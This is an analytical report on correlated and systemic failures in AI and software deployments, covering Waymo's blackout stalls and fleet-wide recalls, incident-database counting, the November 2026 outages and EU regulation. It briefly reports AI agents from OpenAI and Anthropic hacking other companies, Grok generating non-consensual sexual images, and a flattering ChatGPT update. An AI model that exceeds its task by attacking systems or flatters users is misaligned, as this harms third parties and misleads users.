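On an ordinary day, Waymo's cars appear to be much safer than human drivers. Over 271.3 million miles up to June 2026, Waymo reports 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles in its latest comparison, and it estimates that human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had 3.77. That is 82% fewer, or about 841 crashes avoided. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with the federal government, and outsiders can download the list of crashes.

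These figures do not include the delays on 20 December. The comparison counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car, to match police records of human crashes. If a patient got worse while an ambulance waited behind a stalled taxi, that harm would not be counted.

An average rate also can't show whether failures happen together. Waymo calculates its margins of error using a method that treats crashes as independent events. This is reasonable for everyday collisions, but not for a flaw that could affect hundreds of cars within an hour. Suppose such a flaw has a 1% chance each year of causing 2,000 injury crashes in a single day. It would add an average of 20 crashes a year, but there is a 95% chance that five years of records would contain none of them.

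This hypothetical flaw would cause 100 crashes over five years on average, far fewer than the 841 that Waymo estimates its cars have already avoided, so the cars would still be safer overall. A city could therefore welcome the cars because they are safer on average and still need a plan for a day when they all fail at once.

### Recalls that cover the whole fleet

In the United States, a manufacturer issues a recall by filing a formal notice of a safety defect, with a plan to correct it, with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). A recall for a mechanical fault may cover only the cars with parts from one bad batch, but a software fault is present in every car that runs the software, so an error seen in a few taxis can lead to a recall of thousands. Waymo owns its cars and can send them all the same update wirelessly, so nobody has to take them to a garage.

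Four recalls since December 2025 show how well this works:

| Recall | Cars | Defect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Passing stopped school buses | Waymo finished the update in November 2025, but violations continued |
| June 2026 | Nearly 4,000 | Driving past ramp closures into freeway construction zones | Cars entered closed freeway lanes again that autumn |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Not responding properly to police directing traffic | Waymo finished the update before filing the recall |
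| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes and continuing to drive in them | No remedy yet, and freeway rides are suspended |

The recall for police directions shows the system at its best, because one collision led Waymo to update its cars, whereas human drivers learn very little from one another's collisions. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car in the collision had obeyed an officer who was then briefly obstructed. Waymo finished the update on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall notice.

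The school bus recall shows that when a whole fleet is repaired at once, an inadequate repair can reach every car. Wilson's *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (2026) gives the number of cars in the table. The recalled cars could slow down or stop for a bus with flashing red lights and then drive past it. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) explains that NHTSA began to investigate in November 2026 whether the update had fixed the defect, because most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo reported that every car had received it.

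Closed freeway lanes have been the most persistent problem. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) covered the June recall. Waymo then recorded eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). If 11 incidents fell at random over those 40 days, there would be about a 10% chance of three or more on the same day, so the dates alone are weak evidence that the failures were linked. Rivers also describes three taxis driving into an active construction zone. This shared location is stronger evidence of a link, since identical software is likely to repeat its mistake when it encounters the same cones and signs.

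The next day, another Waymo car tried to overtake police who were slowing freeway traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their use there "an imminent hazard to public safety" (quoted in Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide, its second freeway pause of 2026. It had offered these rides in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

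The June recall suggests that earlier versions of the software had the same weakness, in which case a rollback would not have helped. Keeping every car off the freeway is a crude substitute, but it works immediately, even before engineers understand the defect. The cars can still use city streets, so most of the service continues. During the blackout, by contrast, Waymo had to get the cars out of the way, and some could not move.

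None of these four recalls concerned the blackout. Recalls address vehicle defects, and the number of remote workers available to help is not a vehicle defect. A regulator who looks only for defective vehicles could therefore miss a danger that exists only when many vehicles operate together.

### Delays to ambulances, fire engines and buses

The stalls on 20 December had a shared cause, although the details come largely from Waymo. Many cars followed the same rule in the same blackout and depended on the same remote staff. The city compared 42 incidents within ten hours with a usual figure of six. The comparison is rough, because a blackout gives people more reasons to report a blocked street, but a sevenfold rise is too large to dismiss.

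This case has better evidence of wider consequences than most in earlier sections, because the stalled cars affected people who had never ordered a Waymo taxi. The fire department recorded three incidents of the cars hindering its work: the ambulance, the substation fire and another fire that evening. Dispatchers already handling about 40% more emergency calls than usual also had to wait on Waymo's hotline. But the public records contain no death or injury attributed to these delays, and emergency services kept working. The case for calling the failure systemic therefore rests more on its spread into a public service than on the harm shown.

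Waymo resumed most of its service the next day. It also changed the software across its fleet and added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. A California law that took effect in July 2026 requires companies to let emergency workers reach a human operator within 30 seconds. The hotline has to work when dozens of people call at once, so meeting that target on a normal day would prove little.

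Koopman has suggested mock disaster drills with city officials, which would test the cars, the remote staff and the hotline together. The city wants similar exercises and asks that the requirements increase with fleet size, because "systemic risk increases as vehicle volume increases". Hiring staff in proportion to the number of cars might keep waiting times the same, but twice as many stalled cars could still block twice as many streets. At the March hearing, Waymo's representatives would not say how many extra staff they had hired for emergencies.

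## What incident records show about shared causes

During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, while the city counted 42 incidents. A database of AI failures could reasonably list the whole evening as one incident. How incidents are counted matters when searching such records for systemic risk, because a flaw in 10,000 deployments can appear as one incident, as thousands, or not at all.

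### Incidents, issues and variants

The AI Incident Database, a public collection launched in 2020, defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Its editors group press articles and other documents about the same event into one incident, so an incident may have one report or dozens.

In 2022 the database's founder, Sean McGregor, and two colleagues proposed two more categories. An issue is a harm that an AI system might cause but that has not yet happened or been detected. A variant is an incident that involves the same AI system and causes as one already listed, with similar harms, and the editors file it under the earlier entry. Lovable's missing access rules would be an issue until somebody misused an open database. If thieves then stole data from 50 databases, the first theft could become an incident and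 the other 49 its variants.

Variants are the closest the database comes to recording a shared cause. But editors usually have to judge from press reports whether two incidents have the same cause. A researcher who counts only the main entries would also treat 50 thefts as one incident.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published its own definitions of AI incidents and hazards in 2024. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads to harm, such as injury, a breach of rights or the disruption of critical infrastructure. The phrase "series of events" allows one incident to cover many deployments, but doesn't require it to. An AI hazard is something that could plausibly lead to an incident. In 2025 the OECD added a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, so that countries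 can compare their records.

How a database groups failures can greatly change how important shared flaws appear. Suppose that 100 deployments fail in a year, 40 because of one flaw in a common model and 60 for unrelated reasons. If the database lists each failure separately, 40% of its entries come from the shared flaw. If it merges those 40 failures into one incident, only 1 of its 61 entries does, or 1.6%. An engineer who estimated a beta factor from the merged entries would conclude that common causes contribute little to failures.

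Software security databases number flaws instead of harms. The US government's vulnerability database has one entry for Lovable's missing access rules, no matter how many applications lack them. This makes the shared cause easy to find, but the entry doesn't show how many people lost data.

### One fault at Anthropic, entered twice

Companies that monitor online services keep some of the most precise public records of AI failures. On 24 August 2026, Anthropic's Claude models began returning errors. *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 5* (Pulsetic, 2026), which records Anthropic's notices, lists this as a major incident lasting 3 hours 24 minutes. It also lists a minor incident lasting 3 hours 12 minutes at Cursor, a programming tool that runs on Claude among other models.

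The two entries describe the same fault. Cursor's notice attributes its errors to "an upstream Anthropic issue" and links to Anthropic's status page. Without that attribution, a researcher would see two incidents that began 32 minutes apart at different companies, and might take them for a coincidence or for two flaws. Other products that run on Claude may have failed too, but companies that don't publish notices have no entries.

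The entries show where the fault came from but not what it was, and they give little idea of its reach. Pulsetic's users sent at most 76 reports an hour about Claude that day. They sent at most 11 an hour about ChatGPT when it had trouble on 3 September, although hundreds of millions of people use it. These counts depend on who visits the monitoring site, so they don't measure how many people were exposed.

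### How the nuclear industry records common causes

The International Common-cause Failure Data Exchange, which the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency has run since the 1990s, was designed to answer the question about shared causes that AI incident records leave open. Each record covers one event, in which a shared cause directly impairs two or more components over the same period. If three of a plant's four emergency pumps have the same badly fitted seal, the plant reports one event and describes all four pumps.

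Each record includes the number of components exposed and whether each one failed, was degraded, showed early signs of trouble, or was working. Analysts also rate how close together in time the impairments were and how confident they are that the cause was shared. They record the root cause separately from the coupling factor, which is the reason the cause reached several components, such as a common design or the same maintenance crew.

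Deployments that have a flaw but don't fail are as important to the record as those that do fail. Forty failures would be 80% of the deployments with the flaw if 50 had it, but 0.4% if 10,000 did. AI incident databases generally record only the failures, so this rate can't be calculated from them alone.

AI companies could not simply copy the nuclear scheme. Power station operators know how many pumps they have and inspect them on a schedule, whereas the developer of a downloadable model doesn't know how many copies are running. Software may also change every week. A company that hosts its own model knows which customers use which version, so the main obstacle there is willingness to share the data. Even the nuclear exchange restricts its detailed records to participants who contribute their own.

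Confidentiality and press coverage also affect which flaws get recorded. Waymo at first refused to reveal how many cars had stalled, but people could see them in the street. The racial disparities in pymetrics' hiring models produced no event for a journalist to report, and they became known only because the company opened its records to researchers. Legal duties to report serious incidents may fill some of these gaps, though such reports usually go to a regulator rather than the public.

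### Six days of outages in November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, Americans lost access to email, flights and bank accounts, one after another. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) collected explanations from several of the organisations involved. Microsoft and Bank of America have since added to theirs.

| Organisation | Date | Cause it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 12 November | A dormant defect in email gateway servers, exposed by heavy load |
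| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | 13 November | A flood of network traffic that destabilised old equipment |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | An internal software bug |
| United Airlines | 16 November | A technology problem |
| Bank of America | Week of 16 November | Real-time security patching, according to its chief executive |

Wells Fargo, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence agency, also had outages.

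Microsoft's account is the most detailed. A July update had introduced the defect, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026). Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) explains that the defect did no harm until maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had shifted to the email gateways, and North American use was at its peak, all at the same time. With 14% of capacity gone, the remaining servers each had to carry about 16% more (1 ÷ 0.86). Microsoft considers the combined load normal, but the defect made busy servers stop responding, and the system then passed their traffic to the others. More than 80% of the affected servers eventually stopped. Once 80% had stopped, the remaining fifth would have needed to carry five times their usual load.

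This was both a common-cause failure and a cascade. Microsoft assigned it two incident numbers and listed 14 affected services, including its AI assistant Copilot. An AI incident database might include the event because an AI product stopped working, or leave it out because no AI had malfunctioned. It is similarly unclear whether the 2025 Cloudflare failure would be included.

The explanation for an incident can change as people learn more, as it did for the FAA's nationwide ground stop. CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026) cited unnamed sources who blamed a network update that led to a reboot and a crash. Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) reported that the agency then attributed the outage to a flood of data from two sites. In December, AiSeek's *FAA ground stop on Nov. 13 disrupted about 18,000 flights* (2026),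 a machine-written summary, named an incompatibility between two models of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre. These accounts could all be true, since an upgrade can expose an incompatibility that produces a flood of data. But a database editor who had to record a single cause would have recorded a different one after each account.

### Attacks, coincidence or hurried patches

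Many people suspected hackers, or AI agents acting as hackers. Officials denied this from the start, saying they had no indication of a cyberattack on the FAA or of a link to Microsoft's outage the day before (Konkel, 2026, *Legacy tech issue led to FAA's nationwide ground stop*). Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, said he was 98 per cent certain there was no attack. *Trust, but prepare* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) still listed attacks among the sources of the "glitches", but its examples, hacked supermarket refrigerators in Europe and a Google report on AI-run attacks, do not concern these outages.

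Several experts thought the outages were probably unconnected. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the monitoring company Honeycomb, told Walker that the incidents had very little in common. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, pointed out that people see patterns whether or not they exist. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) quotes the journalist John Herrman, who called the cluster a "lumpy coincidence".

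Walker's figures partly support them. Downdetector, a site where people report problems with online services, received nearly 6 million American reports in the seven days to 16 November, the most in any week for a year. But it recorded only three major outages in the previous 30 days, when five is typical. If major outages happen at random at the usual rate, the average is about 1.2 a week, and roughly one week in nine has three or more. So even if all three fell in that week, chance could easily explain them. The number of reports is a poor guide because one email failure can produce hundreds of thousands of them, and frightened people may report more. But Downdetector counts all major outages equally, and one of these led to the longest nationwide halt to flights since September 2001.

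The third explanation is that AI caused some of the outages indirectly. AI models now find security flaws very quickly, so organisations rush to install patches to fix them before attackers can use them. Some of the patches then break things. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a non-profit, told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update fully. He expects the problem to pass once organisations have fixed the underlying flaws, and compares the disruption to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is better than letting it collapse.

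Much of the apparent evidence for this explanation comes from a *Washington Sun* story that bank chiefs and the NSA had blamed AI-driven patches when they spoke to Congress. Forlini, Mathis, VandeHei and Allen all cite the story, and Tangermann (2026) relies on it in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*. Crosscheck's fact-check, *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026), reports that the story depends on three anonymous sources. It rates the story's main claim misleading because the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA had given other explanations in public. Because these articles draw on the same story, they do not count as separate confirmations.

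Forlini has some further support from a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, who linked badly installed patches to the NSA and bank outages. The best evidence came six days after the fact-check, in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026), which reports that Brian Moynihan, the bank's chief executive, blamed real-time security patching for the recent banking glitches. Moynihan is well placed to know about only one bank, and security work is a less embarrassing explanation for him to give than most others.

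The patching explanation is therefore credible for at least one bank and disputed for the NSA. JPMorgan's bug could have come from a patch, but the bank did not say so. The explanation fits the FAA poorly, because replacing copper with fibre is not a response to flaws found by AI. Microsoft's defect came from an update, but the company installed it four months earlier, so a rush in November can't have caused it. Walker writes that most of the outages "have been attributed to software patching", but none of the four company and agency explanations in that article mentions a patch.

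### What would tell them apart

If hurried patches did cause several of the outages, the organisations shared a pressure rather than a fault. A shared fault is the same defect in every system, so correcting it once would have protected them all. Time pressure makes separate mistakes more likely in many places at once, and each bank may install a different patch and break a different system.

| Evidence | Shared fault | Shared pressure | Coincidence |
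|---|---|---|---|
| Change logs | The same patch, file or version in each system | Different changes, with testing cut short | No common kind of change |
| Timing | Failures soon after the same release or trigger | More failures than usual for weeks, above all where patching is heaviest | Clusters no more often than chance predicts |
| Dependency data | A common component or supplier that failed | No common component needed | No common component that failed |
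| Way to prevent a repeat | Correct the defect everywhere | Allow more time and staff for testing | Separate repairs |

A shared pressure can produce correlated failures without a shared fault, so a statistician who saw only the dates might mistake one for the other. Suppose that serious outages normally average one a week and that a rush of patches triples the rate. The share of weeks with four or more outages then rises from about 2% to 35%, although no two outages have the same defect. Distinguishing the two causes requires the change logs.

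Those logs also need a comparison group. If a bank installs patches on nine days out of ten, 90% of its outages will fall on patching days even if patches never cause any. Investigators would need to know whether outages are more common after a patch than at other times, and whether organisations that installed as many patches in the same week stayed online. None of the organisations has published such figures, so the pressure remains a reasonable hypothesis for the week as a whole.

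A shared pressure can be systemic even if the affected systems have no flaw in common. The remedies in earlier sections, such as a rollback or a second supplier, would do little about it. If every bank has to patch at the same time, a customer who switches banks may find the new one struggling too.

### ChatGPT, Claude and Grok on the same morning

On 3 September 2026, three rival chatbots failed within hours of one another. Single outages are common, but it is unusual for all three to go down together, as *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) noted at the time. *Why One Cloud Outage Could Take Down Every AI Company at Once* (The Business Index, 2026) claimed that they had failed "for the same reason" and might have "one landlord".

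The providers' notices don't support that for all three. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) lists the causes the providers gave, and IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) records the times of Anthropic's updates.

| Provider | Time of the trouble (UTC) | Cause it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | First notice 13:26, over by 16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
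| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | 14:43 to about 15:17, then a second period of errors | A routing error, for the first period |
| SpaceXAI (Grok) | About three and a half hours for some services | An outage at its computing centre in Memphis |

A common cause is plausible for the Claude and Grok failures. SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners", and Anthropic is one of its largest customers. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that Anthropic was paying $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis. But Anthropic did not say which infrastructure had failed, and SpaceXAI did not name the partners. Anthropic's records of which data centre handled the failed requests would settle whether the failures shared a cause. Google also rents computing power from SpaceX, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic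 and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026), so any errors in the Google services that ran there would be useful evidence too.

OpenAI's fault looks separate. It began at least 77 minutes after Claude's, and OpenAI's specific explanation, a routing error, doesn't involve Memphis. People who couldn't use Claude may have moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it, which would be a small cascade between competitors. ChatGPT's traffic figures from that morning could test this, but OpenAI's stated cause gives no reason to believe it. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* also found that the providers had identified no common cause.

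The more often each service fails, the less surprising it is that all three failed on the same day. IsDown's *Elevated errors for Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) records a three-hour Claude fault on 24 August and a 14-minute one on 2 September, the day before all three failed. Suppose, for illustration, that each chatbot has a noticeable fault on one day in ten. If the faults are independent, all three fail on the same day about once in 1,000 days. But if a problem at one data centre explains both the Claude and Grok faults, the only remaining coincidence is that ChatGPT also had a fault that day, which has a 1 in 10 chance. When two of the services share a cause, a triple failure can therefore look like much stronger evidence of a single host behind all three than it is.

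Some of OpenAI's outage reports are more useful because they identify a cause. OpenAI (2026) traced errors on 23 July to failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider, which cut traffic to and from one region. The provider's automatic protection against attacks then caused a second wave of disruption. OpenAI attributed another outage to one of its own configuration updates, which was incompatible with an internal service already in use. If every AI company published this much detail, researchers could separate outages that began at a supplier from those that began in-house. To match outages at different companies, they would also need the supplier's name, which OpenAI's summary of the July outage does not give.

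## How European law separates systemic risks from defective products

Most of the outage reports in the previous section were voluntary, and each company chose how much to reveal. Lawmakers can instead decide in advance who must look for a shared flaw, who must report it and who must pay for the damage. The European Union divides these tasks among three laws. The AI Act of 2024 covers, among other things, systemic risks from the most advanced AI models, and the Digital Services Act of 2022 covers systemic risks from the largest online platforms. The revised Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for damage from defective products, including software. A flaw shared by thousands of copies may fall under all three laws or none.

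### The AI Act's definition

The definition is in Article 3, point 65. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, has three elements:

- The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. These are models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and their capabilities are high-impact if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
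- It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning from the model into the products that other companies build on it.

When many products run on one faulty model, the risk spreads across the value chain. The European definition of systemic risk doesn't require those products to fail together or any system to break down, so in these respects it is broader than the definitions from banking. However, it is much narrower in that it requires advanced capabilities.

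How narrowly the law defines systemic risk depends on the word "specific", which Hacker and colleagues think could have three meanings. If it refers to a whole category of risk, such as help with cyberattacks, almost nothing qualifies, because older models pose the same kinds of risk. If it covers any risk from an ability that advanced models have, including plain text generation, almost every risk qualifies. They conclude that the law as written falls between these readings and counts a risk if it is significantly higher in the most advanced models than in others. False statements fit this definition badly, since newer models tend to make fewer of them.

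Even this reading doesn't settle whether to compare rates or totals. Suppose an old model gives dangerous medical advice in 4 of every 10,000 conversations and has a million conversations a month. A new model does so in only 1 of every 10,000 but has 100 million conversations a month. The new model then gives 10,000 dangerous answers a month, compared with the old model's 400. There is a large risk specific to the advanced model if we compare totals, but none if we compare rates. Hacker and colleagues compare totals when they discuss discrimination, arguing that people use the most advanced models more widely. The total matters more for a shared flaw, but it depends on a model's popularity as well as its capabilities.

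### Designation by computing power or by reach

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic calculations such as an addition. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for every parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and every token (a word or part of one) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs

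6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴

operations, just under the limit. With 120 billion parameters it would need 1.08 × 10²⁵ and exceed it, though customers might hardly notice the difference.

The Commission can also designate a model below the limit if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for an overall assessment, and Annex XIII lists seven criteria, including the model's size, its performance in tests and its number of users. The Commission must presume that a model's reach gives it a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it.

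That presumption is the closest thing in the Act to a test for shared flaws in a model with modest capabilities, because it is based on the number of businesses that could inherit one. The European Commission's plain-language explanation likewise says that systemic risks can come from the most advanced models or from others with an equivalent impact. But reach is only one of seven criteria, and the legal definition still refers to high-impact capabilities. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that a company can also argue that its model poses no systemic risk even though it meets the criteria.

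Governments and researchers have criticised the computing threshold since before the Commission could enforce it. France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April 2026 tens of models were about to pass the threshold and the Commission had not committed to changing it. The threshold was still 10²⁵ as of 27 July 2026 (European Commission, *Article 51*).

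Raising the limit would focus the rules on newer models, but it could also exempt older ones that are no safer than before and that thousands of products still use. Hacker and colleagues call this a "moving target problem".

### Duties for the most advanced models

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* lists four extra duties for providers of designated models. Providers must test their models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also keep the models secure and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These duties began on 2 August 2025.

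A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how to meet them. It names four systemic risks that companies must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but Hacker and colleagues doubt that these will get much attention in practice.

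The Code also lists features that can contribute to a systemic risk, such as speed, compounding effects and difficulty of reversal. A flaw that a provider can quickly roll back therefore looks less serious than one that customers keep for years, which fits the evidence from the ChatGPT and Lovable cases. But the Code doesn't name wide copying as a risk in itself.

Companies that follow the Code gain no presumption of conformity with the Act, according to the preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July. Hacker and colleagues write that such companies do gain one. Companies can still use the Code to demonstrate compliance, but signing it does not by itself prove that they comply.

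The reporting duty depends on what counts as a serious incident. The Act's definition covers an AI failure that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

None of the criteria in this list depends on how many deployments fail. One death can be enough, but a fault that stops a thousand services for an afternoon may not count, because the disruption is reversible. The reports will therefore be a poor measure of how often shared flaws cause problems, unless the AI Office also asks which other products have the same flaw.

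### Enforcement since August 2026

The July amendment did not change the definition of systemic risk, the computing limit or the four duties. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test models and require corrections. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* contains the detailed procedures, which took effect on 10 August.

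The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with companies as officials' first choice. The AI Office nevertheless sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would be much less effective for models that users have already downloaded.

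In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had hacked other companies. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to those incidents. Cyberattacks are one of the four risks the Code names, so the outcome may reveal little about how the AI Office would treat an everyday error that many products share.

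### The Digital Services Act and Grok's sexual images

The Digital Services Act uses reach instead of technical capability. Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, about a tenth of the population. It lists four kinds of systemic risk and does not define the term:

- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights;
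- harm to public debate, elections and public security;
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health and children.

The platforms must assess these risks, reduce them and submit to audits. An old and simple recommendation algorithm can count as a source of systemic risk if the platform is big enough, and nobody has to show that it affects the market. Hacker and colleagues prefer this approach to the AI Act's. Other scholars they cite object that an open-ended list of risks leaves too much to political pressure and bargaining with the platforms.

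A user threshold also misses flaws spread across small services. If 1,000 services with 100,000 users each install the same faulty model, up to 100 million people are exposed, but each service is far below the threshold of 45 million users. The AI Act would cover this case if the model were advanced enough, because it addresses risks that spread from a model into other companies' products, while the Digital Services Act addresses risks that spread among the users of one service.

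Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, produced sexual images of people without their consent, and X gave those images a large audience. Hacker and colleagues call the case "a nearly perfect example" of a systemic risk from combining a model with a platform. After manipulated sexual images and possible child abuse material appeared on X, the Commission opened a formal investigation of the company under the Digital Services Act in January 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

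The AI Act's definition fits the case less well, because much simpler image models can also "undress" people in photographs. Lawmakers dealt with this by banning the practice itself. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not offer AI systems intended to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. The ban applies to models of any size and requires no evidence that the harm was systemic. This approach works for harms that lawmakers can describe precisely, but they can't ban flaws that nobody has discovered yet.

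When a large platform contains an AI system, officials start with the platform's own risk assessment under the Digital Services Act. The July amendment confirms this sequence and lets the AI Office investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. Hacker and colleagues argue that the assessment must cover the AI system and the platform together. Testing only the model would not show how widely the platform's recommendations spread the model's mistakes, and reviewing the platform without testing the model could miss what the model can produce.

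### What a claimant must prove

Neither of these laws is mainly about compensating victims. That is the purpose of the revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853. It treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or on the company's servers, but it excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a business. The claimant does not have to show that the company was careless, but must prove three things:

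- Defect: the product lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.
- Damage: somebody died or suffered an injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, or lost property or data. Property used only for work does not count, nor do data used for work.
- Cause: the defect led to the damage.

Someone without access to a language model could find it impossible to prove that the model is defective. If their claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the company fails to do so. If proof is still excessively difficult because the technology is complex, the claimant only has to show that a defect or its causal role is likely. The court then presumes it unless the company rebuts the presumption.

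European courts already have a way of handling shared defects. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a series of pacemakers in which a seal might gradually deteriorate. It held that a court could treat every pacemaker in the series as defective without proof that a particular patient's was faulty. The new Directive preserves this approach for products from which people expect especially high safety. The reasoning should transfer easily to software, because two copies of a program are more alike than two pacemakers, but a claimant would still have to show that the defect caused the damage.

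If a medical app injures a patient because of a defect in the language model it runs on, both the app's maker and the model's developer, as the maker of a component, may be liable. The patient doesn't have to show that other apps using the model failed too.

The Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for the 27 member states to write it into national law. The AI Act applies directly, but an injured person cannot rely on a directive alone to sue a private company. If a country misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing national law as consistently with the Directive as they can, but claimants there may have weaker rights for a time.

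### Two cases under the three laws

OpenAI released ChatGPT's flattering update in April 2025, before the AI Act's duties for advanced models or the new liability rules applied. The table therefore covers a hypothetical similar update released in 2027, along with a hiring model that many employers use.

| Rules | Flattering chatbot update | Flawed hiring model |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, systemic risk | The provider has duties, but flattery may not count | Do not apply |
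| AI Act, high-risk systems | Usually do not apply | Apply from December 2027, with an exception for older designs |
| Digital Services Act, largest services | Apply if the Commission designates the service | Apply only if a designated platform uses the model |
| Product Liability Directive | Covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Does not cover discrimination or a lost job by themselves |

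Evidence is mixed on whether flattery is specific to advanced models. An early test found more of it in larger models, but OpenAI measured less in GPT-5 than in GPT-4o. The Code describes harmful manipulation as a strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, which may not cover OpenAI's case because the company made its model flattering by accident. OpenAI would still have to consider other risks to public health. It would have to report an incident only if the flattery contributed to serious harm, so an update could mislead millions of people without requiring a report.

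The chatbot's large number of users might bring it under the Digital Services Act more easily. Hacker and colleagues report that the Commission was considering whether to designate ChatGPT's search function under the Act. That designation would not necessarily cover ordinary conversations in which the chatbot flatters its users.

A person who developed psychosis after using the chatbot could try to claim compensation. The company might answer that a chatbot's reply is information, which the Directive excludes. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The claimant could respond that the defect is in the software that generates the advice. To show that the update caused the illness, the claimant could ask for the results of trials that compared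 it with the previous version. OpenAI has not published such results for its 2025 update.

The AI Act's rules on systemic risk do not cover the hiring model because it only scores job applicants, so it is not a general-purpose model. This would be true even if every employer in Europe used it. The Act classes AI for recruitment as high-risk, which brings duties on training data, documentation and accuracy. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment among the areas where lawmakers postponed these duties. They now begin on 2 December 2027.

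For shared flaws, an exception for older designs matters more than the delay. A vendor that sells a hiring system to one employer before that date can go on selling identical copies afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This could let the vendor repeat a flaw from the first copy in every later one. The exception would be harder to apply to Pymetrics, whose models screened applicants for 156 employers, because the company trained a new model for most positions. A regulator would have to decide whether models built with the same games and training method, but from different staff, count as an unchanged design.

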